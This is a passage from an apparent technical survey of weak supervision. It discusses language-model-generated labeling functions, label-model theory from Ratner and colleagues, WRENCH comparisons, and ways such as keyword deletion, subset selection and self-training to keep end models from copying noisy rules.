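The results depended heavily on the quality of the language model. The team also tried three models from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, and with all three, asking several questions did worse than asking one on the married-couples task. The two weaker models often answered a question the same way for every example, which made the question useless as a labeling function. Even T0++ needed correction for its bias toward particular answers on this task. The team estimated that bias by giving the model blank inputs, and correcting for it raised F1 from 44.9 to 62.9.

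These models are now several generations old, and newer systems also use language models to generate the material that the functions label. *SALUS*, the 2026 system for auditing database benchmarks, has labeling functions that check whether the results of different queries agree, how a query is built, and whether it matches the question's intent. No single check is reliable enough to determine whether a reference answer is correct, and having experts review every answer would be too expensive.

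### Language models that write labeling functions

Asking a language model about every example is expensive, so later work has the model write labeling functions as programs, which can then run on any number of examples. An earlier system, Snuba (2018), learned simple classifiers from a small labeled set and used them as labeling functions, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) uses code-generation models to write the functions and reports promising results against human-written ones on WRENCH, though it recommends the generated functions as a complement to existing pipelines.

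Lam and colleagues (2026) report scores for both the weak labels and the end model. Their system, EXPONA, uses GPT-4.1 to write its keyword rules and needs a small hand-labeled sample, usually about 1.5% of the data. They compared it with DataSculpt and Alchemist, two earlier systems that also use language models to write labeling functions. All three used the same end model, a small neural network with one hidden layer. The table shows each system's average results over eleven text datasets.

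| System | Coverage | F1 of the weak labels | F1 × coverage | End model F1 | Datasets where the end model beat F1 × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSculpt | 78.6% | 60.0 | 46.4 | 62.0 | 9 of 11 |
| Alchemist | 95.1% | 71.0 | 67.1 | 70.4 | 7 of 11 |
| EXPONA | 98.9% | 80.5 | 79.6 | 76.9 | 2 of 11 |

EXPONA produced the best weak labels and the best end model, but its end model was usually less accurate than the labels it learned from. DataSculpt produced the worst weak labels and the worst end model, yet its end model showed the largest apparent gain over its labels. Much of that gain comes from the abstention penalty in the F1 × coverage column, and without it DataSculpt's average gain shrinks from 15.6 points to 2.0. EXPONA's labeling functions abstained so rarely that its end model could gain almost nothing by expanding coverage.

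The size of the end model probably matters as well. On most tasks, EXPONA combines the votes of up to 60 labeling functions per dataset, some of which use features from a pretrained language model. A network with a single hidden layer may be too weak to match the combined labels. The comparison is also inexact, because Lam and colleagues scored the weak labels on the training examples and the end model on separate test examples. Still, better labeling functions don't guarantee a larger gain from the end model, and a team whose functions already label nearly every example should check whether it needs an end model.

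### Which deployments get published

Teams rarely publish failures. A company whose end model does no better than its labeling functions' votes can use the votes or hire annotators, and has little reason to write a paper. Nobody has counted how many projects tried weak supervision and gave it up, so we can't tell from the published cases how often it succeeds.

Many of the reports also come from one circle of researchers. At least one of Ré, Ratner and Hancock, who helped develop Snorkel or data programming, co-wrote each of the Google, hip-implant and genetics papers. Fries worked on the hip-implant project, Trove and the experiments with prompted language models, whose four authors were all at Snorkel AI, the company that grew out of the Snorkel project. At LinkedIn, the person who reported the results also designed the method. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the people who built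 these systems knew how to write good labeling functions and had good reason to keep improving them until they worked, so a team using the method for the first time might do worse.

Most of these projects also used clean labels for more than the final test. Google's developers consulted hand-labeled development sets of more than 10,000 examples each while writing the functions and tuning the end model. Callahan and colleagues also refined their functions on annotated notes. The reported gains were therefore obtained with labeling functions that people had already corrected against clean labels. A project without clean labels could not make those corrections or notice that its end model performed worse than the functions' votes.

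## Combining the votes, and what the first guarantees assumed

Label models estimate each labeling function's accuracy from how often the functions agree, and under the right assumptions the agreement rates determine it. In 2016, Ratner and colleagues built on this idea to prove a theorem about the whole pipeline, including the end model. If one of the theorem's assumptions holds, an end model cannot improve on a well-fitted label model, even though the theorem is often cited as the reason weak supervision works.

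### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The simplest model in the 2016 paper describes each labeling function i with two numbers. The function votes on an example with probability βᵢ, and its vote is correct with probability αᵢ. Both classes are equally common, and the votes are conditionally independent, so given the true label, one function's vote says nothing about another's. If Λ is a row of votes and Y is the true label, their joint probability is

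½ · ∏ᵢ P(Λᵢ | Y),

where P(Λᵢ | Y) is βᵢαᵢ for a correct vote, βᵢ(1 − αᵢ) for a wrong vote and 1 − βᵢ for an abstention. Since nobody observes Y, the fitting procedure adds up the probabilities for both possible values of Y. It then looks for the α and β that make the observed label matrix as probable as possible.

A small example shows why the matrix can reveal the accuracies. Suppose three functions can each vote either way, with accuracies of 75%, 80% and 90%. Two functions agree when both are right or both are wrong. The 75% and 80% functions therefore agree on 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65% of the examples on which both vote. The 75% and 90% functions agree on 70%, and the 80% and 90% functions on 74%.

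Someone who knows only these agreement rates can recover the accuracies. Let eᵢ = 2αᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a function that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. Under conditional independence, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product eᵢeⱼ, so the three products are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.48. Then

e₁² = (e₁e₂)(e₁e₃) / (e₂e₃) = 0.30 × 0.40 / 0.48 = 0.25,

which gives e₁ = 0.5 and an accuracy of 75%. The same calculation gives 80% and 90% for the others. FlyingSquid, a label model that Fu and colleagues published in 2020, is based on triplets of this kind.

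Two functions would not be enough, because an agreement rate of 65% fits accuracies of 75% and 80% but also 65% and 100%. Even three functions allow a second solution, in which every eᵢ is negative and the accuracies are 25%, 20% and 10%. Functions with these accuracies would agree just as often, so the method has to assume that the functions are better than chance.

The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in the agreement rates. If the 75% and 80% functions happened to agree on 70% of a sample instead of 65%, the three estimates would be 79%, 85% and 85%, and the best function would look no better than the second best. Real data often has few examples on which to measure agreement. At the 1.4% overlap of the 2016 news task, only about 1,400 of 100,000 examples would have more than one vote, and those would have to cover 780 possible pairs of functions.

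The independent model also doesn't fit labeling functions like `lf_ctd_causes`, which can only vote true, because it assumes that each function votes for both classes equally often. A more general version in the same paper has extra terms for such functions. It still assumes conditional independence unless the user specifies which functions depend on each other. Without that information, it will overestimate the accuracy of functions that share a mistake.

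### What Theorem 1 proves

Ratner and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers both stages of the pipeline for a linear end model, which adds up weighted features of the example. It has these conditions:

- The independent model is correct. Some values of α and β reproduce the true joint distribution of votes and labels exactly. Each function votes on 30–50% of the examples and is right on 80–90% of those.
- The votes are sufficient. Given the votes on an example, its features carry no further information about its true label.
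- Training the end model works. On average, its loss on the label model's probabilities comes within some amount χ of the lowest possible.

Let m be the number of labeling functions, at least 2,000 in this simplified version, and let ε be the target error. If the number of unlabeled examples is at least

(356 / ε²) · ln(m / 3ε),

then the expected squared errors of the estimates of α and β, each summed over all the functions, are at most mε². That corresponds to a typical error of about ε per function. The end model's expected loss on the true labels exceeds that of the best linear model by at most χ + ε/(27ρ), where ρ is the strength of a penalty on large weights.

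For 2,000 functions and ε = 0.05, the formula requires about 1.35 million examples. Halving ε to 0.025 more than quadruples this, to 5.8 million. The constants are of no practical use, because the theorem already assumes that every accuracy is between 80% and 90%. Guessing 85% for every function is therefore never off by more than five points, and the guarantee for 1.35 million examples is no better.

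The rate at which the required data grows matters more. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the amount of data grows as one over the squared error, the usual rate for learning from clean labels. But clean labels require people to label all of that data. Here the examples are unlabeled and the number of labeling functions stays fixed, so the user's work doesn't grow with the dataset. In earlier theory on crowdsourcing, the number of workers grew without limit.

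Theorem 2 in the same paper extends the result to votes that are not conditionally independent. The user declares, for instance, that two functions are near-duplicates or that one corrects the other, and the label model estimates how strong each dependency is. The required data grows at the same rate, but fitting takes more computation. On the disease-tagging task, declaring dependencies raised F1 by 2.3 points. The theorem still requires a correct model and sufficient votes, and it also requires that the votes usually leave little doubt about the label.

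### Why sufficient votes leave no room for a gain

The first guarantees assume the sufficiency condition because the end model trains on the label model's probabilities. For sentence 4 from the toy matrix, "None of the patients taking G developed H", the noise-aware loss pulls the end model toward the label model's probability of 0.8, although a reader would put it near zero. Minimizing the loss on weak labels is equivalent, on average, to minimizing the loss on true labels if 0.8 is the right probability regardless of the sentence's wording, which the sufficiency condition ensures.

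If the condition held, then among all sentences with the same votes as sentence 4, those containing "none of the patients" would be true just as often as the rest, so no classifier could use the wording to tell true sentences from false ones. If 80% of these sentences were true, the best a classifier could do would be to label them all true, as the label model already does. An end model could still outperform majority vote, because it learns from better-weighted labels, and it could outperform a label model with bad estimates. It could not outperform a well-fitted label model on covered examples, so pseudolabel correction would be impossible.

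Coverage expansion would also be impossible. Examples on which every function abstains all have the same votes, so under the sufficiency condition their features carry no information about their labels. In the independent model, abstentions are equally likely for both classes, so the end model could do no better than a coin flip on these examples. Lang and colleagues call the condition difficult to justify and point out that training a classifier would bring no gain if it held.

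The Snorkel paper cites the 2016 analysis to explain why more unlabeled data improves the end model, then gives the magnesium sentence as an example, which the network classified correctly although no labeling function had voted on it. Under the theorem's assumptions, that success could only have been luck. Phrases that occur together with the rules can help the network only if they carry information that the votes don't, and the theorem assumes that they carry none.

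Theorem 1 therefore compares the end model with the best linear model on the same features, not with the votes. If the features are poor, the best linear model may be much worse than the label model, and the theorem would still hold.

### A bound that doesn't assume sufficient votes

Fu and colleagues' FlyingSquid paper includes an error bound for the end model. Lang and colleagues simplify it for a case with two equally common classes, equal coverage of both and the same weak-label error rate a in both. If c is the coverage, the end model's error is at most

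c · 4a(1 − a) + (1 − c).

At a = 0.2, the first part is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64. The weak labels are wrong on 20% of the covered examples, but the bound guarantees only that the end model is wrong on at most 64% of them. The table also gives the overall bound at 40% coverage, as in the invented test set used earlier, next to the error of an end model that copies the weak labels and guesses on the rest.

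| Weak-label error | Bound on covered examples | Overall bound at 40% coverage | Copying and guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60.0% | 30% |
| 5% | 19% | 67.6% | 32% |
| 10% | 36% | 74.4% | 34% |
| 20% | 64% | 85.6% | 38% |

The bound on covered examples is higher than the weak labels' error for any error rate between zero and 75%, so it can't establish pseudolabel correction in any realistic case. When the weak-label error is above about 15%, the bound exceeds 50%, the error rate of a coin flip. It can't show coverage expansion either, because every uncovered example counts as an error.

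A loose bound doesn't contradict the measured gains, since the true error can be far below it. But a tighter derivation alone would not explain them. The word-weight model described earlier fits its weak labels perfectly and gains nothing. Any bound that applies to every end model with a perfect fit must also apply to that one, so with 20% weak-label error and 40% coverage, the bound can't go below 38%. A bound that allows a gain has to use a property of the end model or the data that rules out copying, as Lang and colleagues' own bounds do.

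### When weighting the votes helps

Much of the early theory was about estimating the labeling functions' accuracies. In the Snorkel paper, Ratner and colleagues measure how much a vote weighted by such estimates improves on majority vote. They define its modeling advantage as the share of examples it gets right where majority vote is wrong or tied, minus the share where the reverse happens. In the toy matrix, weighting settles the tie on sentence 3 and changes no other answer, so the advantage is one in five, or 20 percentage points. This slightly overstates the benefit, because a coin flip would settle the tie correctly half the time.

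How much weighting the votes can help depends on the vote density, which is the average number of votes per example. With few votes, labeling functions rarely disagree, and weights matter only when they do. If the functions are independent, the expected advantage of even the best weights is at most proportional to the square of the density, so halving the density cuts that limit to a quarter.

With very many votes, majority vote is almost always right by itself. If every function votes with probability p, the average accuracy is α and the average number of votes is d, the expected advantage is at most

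exp(−2p(α − ½)²d).

The simplified Theorem 1 is well inside this range. Its 2,000 functions cast at least 600 votes per example and are right at least 80% of the time, so the best weights could correct fewer than one label in a trillion. That many independent votes almost determine the true label, so the features can add almost nothing and the sufficiency condition nearly holds as well. By comparison, Snorkel's real tasks had 1.2 to 2.3 votes per example.

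Weighting should help most between these extremes, where many examples have a few conflicting votes. The table shows the modeling advantage on Snorkel's tasks, along with the scores of end models trained on either an unweighted average of the votes or the label model's output. The two tasks not yet described are Radiology, detecting abnormal chest X-rays with labels from the written reports, and Crowd, judging the sentiment of tweets about the weather. The scores are F1 except for Crowd (accuracy) and Radiology (the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one).

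| Task | Votes per example | Modeling advantage | End model, unweighted votes | End model, label model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 2.3 | 7.0 | 67.0 | 72.0 | +5.0 |
| CDR | 1.8 | 4.9 | 42.0 | 45.3 | +3.3 |
| Spouses | 1.4 | 4.4 | 52.8 | 54.2 | +1.4 |
| Chem | 1.2 | 0.1 | 48.6 | 54.1 | +5.5 |
| EHR | 1.2 | 2.8 | 80.9 | 81.4 | +0.5 |
| Crowd | – | – | 62.5 | 65.6 | +3.1 |

The label model improved the end model on all six tasks. Ratner and colleagues report an average gain of 5.81%, which is again a mean of relative changes. The average absolute gain is 3.1 points.

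Weighting the votes corrected almost none of Chem's labels, yet Chem's end model gained the most. Snorkel includes an optimizer that predicts the modeling advantage from the label matrix and skips the label model if the prediction is too low. For Chem it selected majority vote, which made each run 1.8 times faster but would apparently have lowered the end model's score by 5.5 points. The mismatch may arise because the modeling advantage counts only labels that switch class, while the end model trains on probabilities, which can improve without any label switching. It may also be due to chance, since the Chem test set contains so few true pairs.

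### Label models compared on the same end models

In the 2021 WRENCH benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained the same end models on the output of six label models, which allows a broader comparison. The table gives average scores for five of the label models, leaving out a weighted variant of majority vote. The first two columns of scores cover 14 classification datasets, and the other columns cover only the ten text datasets among them. Each end-model score is the better of two averages, one for training on hard labels and one for training on probabilities.

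| Label model | No end model | Logistic regression | BERT | RoBERTa with COSINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9 | 69.2 | 72.8 | 78.9 |
| Dawid and Skene | 53.4 | 65.1 | 66.9 | 72.8 |
| Data programming | 55.5 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 72.8 |
| MeTaL | 58.4 | 68.1 | 70.3 | 76.5 |
| FlyingSquid | 45.0 | 59.3 | 51.1 | 62.2 |

MeTaL has the best average when the label models' output is the final answer. When an end model is trained on that output, majority vote has the best average with all six end models in the benchmark, including the three not shown. The choice of end model also matters more than the choice among the better label models. With BERT, replacing MeTaL with majority vote adds 2.5 points, while replacing BERT with RoBERTa and COSINE, a self-training method, adds about 6 points with either label model.

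These averages are less reliable than they look because they mix accuracy with F1, and a few very low scores on individual datasets have a large effect. On the text-message spam task, BERT reaches an F1 of 94.9 when trained on majority-vote probabilities and 32.0 when trained on those from data programming. Without that dataset, data programming's average with BERT moves from 5.6 points behind majority vote to 0.8 ahead, while MeTaL's stays behind.

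The ranking also changes from dataset to dataset. FlyingSquid has by far the lowest average scores, yet it supplied the labels for the best-scoring method on four of the 14 datasets, compared with only one for majority vote. FlyingSquid's labels produced the benchmark's best result on the married-couples task when used with BERT and COSINE, but an F1 of zero with plain RoBERTa. A team with a clean validation set could try several label models and keep the best. Without a validation set, majority vote is the safer choice because it rarely fails badly.

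On the eight datasets for finding names and similar phrases, the best label model was a conditional hidden Markov model, which uses neighboring words and the text itself. It beat majority vote by 1.9 points of F1 when applied directly, but training BERT on each method's labels cut that lead by about half, to 0.9 points.

Better label models can still help when the functions differ a lot in quality. In WRENCH's simulations, the label models' results differed more as the functions' accuracies became more varied, and less as the functions voted more often. Zhang and colleagues also generated labeling functions for two real datasets and selected those whose accuracy changed most from one part of the data to another. Data programming, MeTaL and FlyingSquid did clearly better than majority vote on these datasets, even though all three assume that a function is equally accurate everywhere. Trove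 is another example, since its label model contributed more than its end model.

Lang and colleagues conclude from WRENCH that combining the rules is not the important part of weak supervision, because most methods don't significantly beat majority vote once the final classifier is trained. That seems right on average. But a bad label model can ruin an end model, as the spam task shows, and developers can also use the label model's accuracy estimates to see which of their functions need work.

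### Label probabilities without assuming independence

More recent work tries to measure how far a team can trust the label model's probabilities. Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, make no assumption about how the votes depend on each other. Their method considers every assignment of label probabilities consistent with what is known about the functions. Abstention and disagreement rates come directly from the unlabeled data. In the experiments, the functions' error rates came from 100 labeled examples, with a margin for sampling error. For any group of examples, the method then finds the lowest and highest share of positives among those assignments.

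Suppose one function labels 100 examples, marks 60 of them positive, and has an error rate between 15% and 25%. If it made 25 errors and all were among the 60, only 35 of the 60 would truly be positive. If all of its errors were among the other 40 examples, all 60 would be. The interval for the share of true positives in the group is therefore 58% to 100%. For a group of only 20 of these positives, the errors could include all 20 or none, so the interval is an uninformative 0% to 100%. More functions add constraints and can narrow the interval. Álvarez and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are loose for small groups or when there are few functions.

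If the margins contain the functions' true error rates, the intervals are valid for all groups at once, so a team can search freely for groups with unreliable labels. For example, it could select all examples with a predicted probability above 0.9. An interval of 0.5 to 0.7 for that group would show that the label model is badly overconfident, and the noise-aware loss would use those overconfident probabilities as training targets for the end model.

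The same approach can also produce weak labels, by choosing the probabilities that minimize the worst-case loss the facts allow. Across eight datasets, these labels had an average error of 18%, compared with 28.5% for majority vote and 33% for Snorkel's label model. The comparison favors the new method because it used the 100 labeled examples, while the other two used none. An older method that used the same labeled examples had an average error of 24.5%. Álvarez and colleagues didn't train end models on these labels, and the WRENCH results suggest that much of an advantage at this stage can disappear in training.

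## Choosing and training the end model so that it does not copy the rules

Two end models trained on the same weak labels can differ in accuracy by 30 points. An end model can reduce its training loss by learning either the rule that produced the labels or the distinction the rule's author had in mind, which the labels match less exactly. Which one it learns depends on its input features, its pretraining and how long it is trained.

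### Word counts and sentence embeddings

In their 2024 paper, Lang and colleagues compared two linear classifiers on the "incredible" and "horrible" rules, which covered 6% of the IMDb movie reviews. One was a bag-of-words model, which uses the number of times each word occurs in the review. The other used the review's SentenceBERT embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs for SentenceBERT.

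| Reviews (share of the data) | Weak labels | Bag of words | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, negative (4%) | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Covered, positive (2%) | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Uncovered, negative (46%) | – | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Uncovered, positive (48%) | – | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| All reviews | – | 50.1 | 81.8 |
| All reviews, after training on clean labels | – | 84.9 | 89.4 |

The bag-of-words result matches the word-weight model described earlier, which uses only the two keywords. That model has the same accuracy as the weak labels on covered reviews and puts all uncovered reviews in the same class, here the negative one.

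Word counts contain enough information for the task. With clean labels, the bag-of-words model is only 4.5 points less accurate than SentenceBERT, but with weak labels it is 31.7 points less accurate.

A linear classifier on the embeddings can't single out the two words so easily. In one of the paper's examples, the rule gives a positive label to a review complaining that watching a film "was an incredible burden". An embedding reflects the meaning of the whole text, so this review probably lies close to other complaints, including some that contain "horrible" and are labeled correctly. Fitting the wrong label would push the classifier toward misclassifying those neighbors, which would raise its training loss. Lang and colleagues' theory formalizes this idea with a property called expansion.

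The bag-of-words result is probably a worst case, because ordinary training would usually also put some weight on words that often occur near "incredible" or "horrible". Many word-based models do better, such as Google's logistic regressions, which outperformed their label model.

Gao and Goswami (2021), in *The Word is Mightier than the Label*, found a much smaller difference on the same movie reviews. They used more than 100 keyword functions and trained random forests, which combine many decision trees. Replacing clean labels with weak ones lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 74.9% with word-count features, but only from 77.2% to 76.8% with BERT embeddings, which put the embeddings ahead. Copying was also harder here, because the experiment used many more keywords and compressed the word counts into 500 combined features.

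### How pretraining affects what the model learns first

Fine-tuning a whole language model removes the restriction that protected the linear classifier, because the model can learn to detect a keyword and so could copy the rules. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested whether pretraining makes the model learn something other than the rules first. They took three versions of RoBERTa, pretrained on 1 million, 10 million and 100 billion words, and fine-tuned each on weak labels. Throughout fine-tuning, they scored each model's test predictions against both the clean and the weak labels.

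Comparing a model's accuracy on the weak labels with its accuracy on clean labels helps show whether it is learning to copy the rules or to predict the correct labels. If 80% of the weak labels are correct, a model that copies them perfectly scores 100% on the weak labels and 80% on the clean ones, while a model that is always right scores the reverse.

The two models with little pretraining tended to fit the weak labels faster than the clean ones, and they struggled to outperform the weak labels at any point in training. The model pretrained on 100 billion words agreed more with the clean labels early on, although it had trained only on weak ones. As training continued, it fit the weak labels more closely and began to reproduce their mistakes.

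Zhu and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes a model favor general linguistic patterns over the superficial ones in the weak labels. A pretrained model already represents something like the sentiment or topic of a text, so a small adjustment fits most of the labels. The rules' mistakes don't follow sentiment or topic, so the model needs further training to fit them. The clearest evidence for this comes from comparing the models pretrained on 10 million and 100 billion words, because they have the same architecture. The 1-million-word model is also smaller, so its results could partly reflect its size.

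### When to stop training

The well-pretrained model is most accurate before it has fully fitted the weak labels, so stopping early can determine whether it outperforms the rules or copies them. The usual method is to stop when the score on held-out labeled examples no longer improves. This works poorly when the held-out labels come from the same rules, because they contain the same kinds of mistakes. In the case above, a perfect copy of the rules would score 100% and a perfect classifier only 80%.

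Zhu and colleagues tested five training methods, from plain fine-tuning to COSINE, on eight datasets. When they used weak labels to choose the stopping time and other settings, the end models barely outperformed the weak labels and did no better than models with randomly chosen settings. Choosing a good stopping time therefore usually requires some clean labels.

Lang and colleagues' SentenceBERT classifier is an exception. It reached 81.8% even though they decided when to stop training by using the weak labels on a held-out 20% of the covered reviews. The stopping time probably mattered less because a linear classifier on fixed embeddings couldn't fit many of the rule's mistakes, no matter how long it trained. A team without any clean labels may be safer training a restricted model like this than fine-tuning a whole model.

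### Regularization and soft labels

Regularization changes training to discourage a model from fitting its labels too closely. A common form penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that "incredible" and "masterpiece" always appear together in the covered reviews and the model needs a total score of 2 to fit them. A weight of 2 on "incredible" alone has a penalty of 4, while a weight of 1 on each word has a penalty of 2. The penalized model therefore uses both words, so it can classify an uncovered review that contains only "masterpiece". In real reviews the words would appear together less reliably, so the effect would be weaker.

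Lang and colleagues mention this penalty as a way to keep a bag-of-words model from relying on the two keywords alone. They trained their own classifiers with a related technique, weight decay, but didn't compare results with and without it, so their experiment doesn't show how much it helps.

Soft labels also reduce the pressure to copy. Zhang and colleagues found in WRENCH that they worked better than hard labels in most cases, particularly for deeper end models. However, they only modestly reduce the effect of a single wrong label. With the logarithmic loss, a label's pull on the model's log-odds is the difference between the model's prediction and the label. In the toy matrix, sentence 4 is false but has a weak label of 0.8. If the end model correctly predicts 0.1, the soft label pulls it toward the wrong answer with a strength of 0.7, compared with 0.9 for a hard label of true. An end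 model that reproduced the soft labels exactly would still make all of the label model's mistakes.

Soft labels from majority vote often don't reflect how reliable each vote is. If only one function votes on an example, it gets 100% of the vote, so the soft label is identical to the hard one.

### Hiding the rule's keywords

When the rules are keyword searches, a more direct remedy is to delete the keywords from the training text. *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* (Dong, Wang and Shang, 2023) studied labels from such searches on six text datasets. In one example, a post about pointless car features mentioned power windows. The keyword "windows" gave it the label "computer", although it came from a group of posts on sports and cars.

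They first tested whether the problem was the number of wrong labels or the way the errors arose. They took the same documents with their true labels and flipped some at random, matching the keyword labels' error rate in each class and how often one class was mislabeled as another. A classifier trained on the randomly flipped labels usually had high confidence in the correct labels and low confidence in the wrong ones. A classifier trained on the keyword labels often had high confidence in the wrong labels too. It could learn the keyword errors because each mislabeled document contained the keyword that caused the error, whereas the random errors followed no pattern.

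Dong and colleagues then deleted the matching keywords from each document and trained a BERT classifier on the remaining text. They kept the half of the weak labels in which this classifier had the most confidence, and trained the final model on them with five rounds of self-training. On a five-topic version of the 20 Newsgroups dataset, accuracy rose from 80.1% with all the weak labels to 86.4%. Using only the correct labels, which requires knowing the true answers, gave 90.6%, so selecting labels this way achieved 60% of the improvement from perfect selection.

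The method also works when nobody has kept a list of the keywords. In that case, Dong and colleagues delete most of the words at random. If a document has one keyword and n other words that indicate its topic, and each word is deleted with probability p, the chance of losing the keyword but keeping at least one other useful word is

p · (1 − pⁿ).

For a typical news item in the AGNews dataset, n is about 27, and the best p is about 0.88. The chance is then about 85%, even though only four or five of the item's 39 words remain. Random deletion raised accuracy to 84.4% on the five-topic Newsgroups data and to 86.2% on AGNews, where using only correct labels gave 86.3%.

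Random deletion might help only because it makes memorization harder, so the team also tested a version that always kept the keywords and deleted only other words. It did much worse, although it usually removed only one or two fewer words per document. Deleting all the keywords first and then other words at random did only slightly better than random deletion alone. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did worse than random deletion, except in a form that drops whole words and is nearly the same method. Combining random deletion with early stopping was consistently better than early stopping alone. These results are good evidence that hiding the keywords helps beyond the general effect of regularization.

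Random deletion brought no significant improvement when Dong and colleagues applied it to X-Class, which assigns labels by comparing embeddings of documents and class names. Those labels don't depend on a few words, so deleting words can't reliably remove the cause of an error. A database lookup such as `lf_ctd_causes` poses a similar problem, because its "keywords" are the names of the chemical and the disease.

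### Training on the most reliable weak labels

In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) instead left the text unchanged and discarded the labels that looked least reliable. They ranked the labels with the cut statistic, an older method for finding mislabeled examples. It compares each covered example's label with those of its nearest neighbors, here the 20 closest examples in a pretrained model's embeddings. A label that differs from most of the neighbors' labels is probably wrong.

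Suppose the weak labels are half positive and half negative. By chance, an example would disagree with 10 of its 20 neighbors on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. An example that disagrees with 15 has a score of (15 − 10)/2.2, or about 2.2, and is a good candidate for removal. One that disagrees with only three has a score of about −3.1 and probably has the right label. The actual method also gives closer neighbors more weight. It then keeps a chosen fraction of the examples, those with the lowest scores.

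The experiments covered seven WRENCH text datasets, five label models and two end models. Selection improved average test accuracy in 61 of the 70 combinations, and the mean gain over all 70 was 3.65 points. The table shows percent accuracy for majority-vote labels.

| Dataset | BERT, all labels | BERT, selected labels | RoBERTa, all labels | RoBERTa, selected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 78.3 | 81.9 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
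| Yelp reviews | 86.9 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 95.2 |
| YouTube spam | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| TREC question types | 66.8 | 71.8 | 67.6 | 72.9 |
| SemEval relations | 85.2 | 92.5 | 85.8 | 92.1 |
| ChemProt relations | 57.4 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 59.1 |
| AGNews topics | 86.6 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 88.0 |

In these experiments, the cut statistic used embeddings from the same pretrained model that then became the end model. BERT's embeddings, for example, contained enough information before fine-tuning to identify many of the wrong labels, but fine-tuning BERT on all the labels did not make full use of that information. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that further training can override what a pretrained model got right at first.

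Better embeddings can make the selection more accurate. On the chemical and disease task, BERT's F1 was 58.2 when trained on all the labels, 59.6 on a subset selected with BERT embeddings, and 61.1 on a subset selected with BioBERT embeddings. The cut statistic was also more reliable than the label model's confidence. On Yelp, it selected more accurate subsets for all five label models.

Discarding labels also leaves the end model with fewer examples to learn from. Lang and colleagues prove a bound that describes this tradeoff between label accuracy and the number of examples, under the strong assumption that, within each true class, the weak labels' errors are unrelated to the end model's input. If positive and negative weak labels are each wrong with probability a, the bound on the extra error is proportional to 1/((1 − 2a)√n), where n is the number of training examples. If selection cuts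 a from 20% to 10%, the bound improves as long as more than about 56% of the examples remain.

The team used clean validation labels to choose what fraction of the data to keep, and 100 of these labels were enough to keep most of the benefit. Without clean labels, they suggest keeping 60%, which had the best median gain, 1.7 points. Changing suspicious labels to match their neighbors, instead of discarding them, mostly did not help. Near the boundary between two classes, most of an example's neighbors may also be mislabeled. Selection can also leave mainly easy examples, so the end model may do worse on unusual cases even if its average accuracy rises.

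### Signs that an end model is copying

One warning sign is near-zero training error on weak labels known to contain many mistakes. If 20% of the weak labels are wrong, an end model that is always right has a training error of 20%. A much lower error means the model has learned many of the mistakes.

An end model with a higher training error may be disagreeing with the wrong labels or with the right ones, so the higher error doesn't prove that it has corrected anything. In the 2024 SentenceBERT experiment by Lang and colleagues, both happened. The table gives error rates on covered reviews, and the end model's rate is the highest of five training runs. If the figures in each row come from the same run, they can also be used to calculate how many labels the end model corrected and how many new errors it made.

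| Covered reviews | Weak labels wrong | End model disagrees with weak labels | End model wrong | Labels corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 4% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 35% | 13.5% | 15.5% |

On negative reviews, most of the end model's disagreements with the weak labels were corrections. On positive reviews, it disagreed more than twice as often, but slightly more than half of those disagreements were new errors.

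Chance accuracy on uncovered examples is another sign of copying. Checking each class separately is important, since the bag-of-words model was right on every uncovered negative review and wrong on every uncovered positive one. Even without clean labels, a team can see whether a model puts nearly all uncovered examples in one class. For keyword rules, the team can also delete the keyword from some covered examples and rerun the model. If the predictions often change even though the remaining text still makes the answer clear, the model is probably relying on the keyword.

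## Using examples on which every labeling function abstains

The standard pipeline leaves an example out of the end model's training set when every labeling function abstains on it. In *Self-Training with Weak Supervision*, Karamanolakis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found that the labeling functions for six common datasets left an average of 40% of examples without a label. The share was 75% on the married-couples task and 86% on MIT-R, a task of tagging words in restaurant searches.

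Several methods return these examples to the training set by labeling them, using either the end model's own predictions or similar covered examples. Their papers report large gains, but much of the improvement comes from relabeling covered examples or from comparison with a badly tuned baseline. Adding the uncovered examples helps mainly when the labeling functions cover little of the data.

### What the training set loses

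Dropping uncovered examples shrinks the training set and skews it. In Lang and colleagues' movie-review experiment, every training review contained "incredible" or "horrible", so the end model wasn't trained on any reviews that praised or criticized a film without those words. About two thirds of the training reviews were negative, although the two classes were equally common in the full data.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Impacts of Semi-supervised Learning for Programmatic Weak Supervision*, separated the effect of having fewer training examples from the effect of skew in which examples are covered. To rule out label errors, they used clean labels to train end models on the full training set, on only the covered examples, and on a random sample the size of the covered set. Where the covered examples did much worse than the full set, the random sample usually did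 nearly as well as the full set, so most of the loss came from the skew. Collecting more raw text wouldn't fix this, because the same labeling functions would cover the same kinds of examples.

On some tasks the skew hardly matters. On IMDb, Yelp and AGNews, models trained on only the covered examples, with clean labels, scored within 2 points of models trained on the full set, even when the labeling functions covered only 10–20% of the data.

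### Self-training on confident predictions

The simplest remedy is self-training. The end model trains on the weak labels, then predicts a label for every uncovered example. Predictions above a confidence threshold are added to the training set, and the cycle repeats. If the model learns in the first round that "after magnesium administration" suggests causation, it can learn other phrases in the second round from uncovered sentences that contain that phrase.

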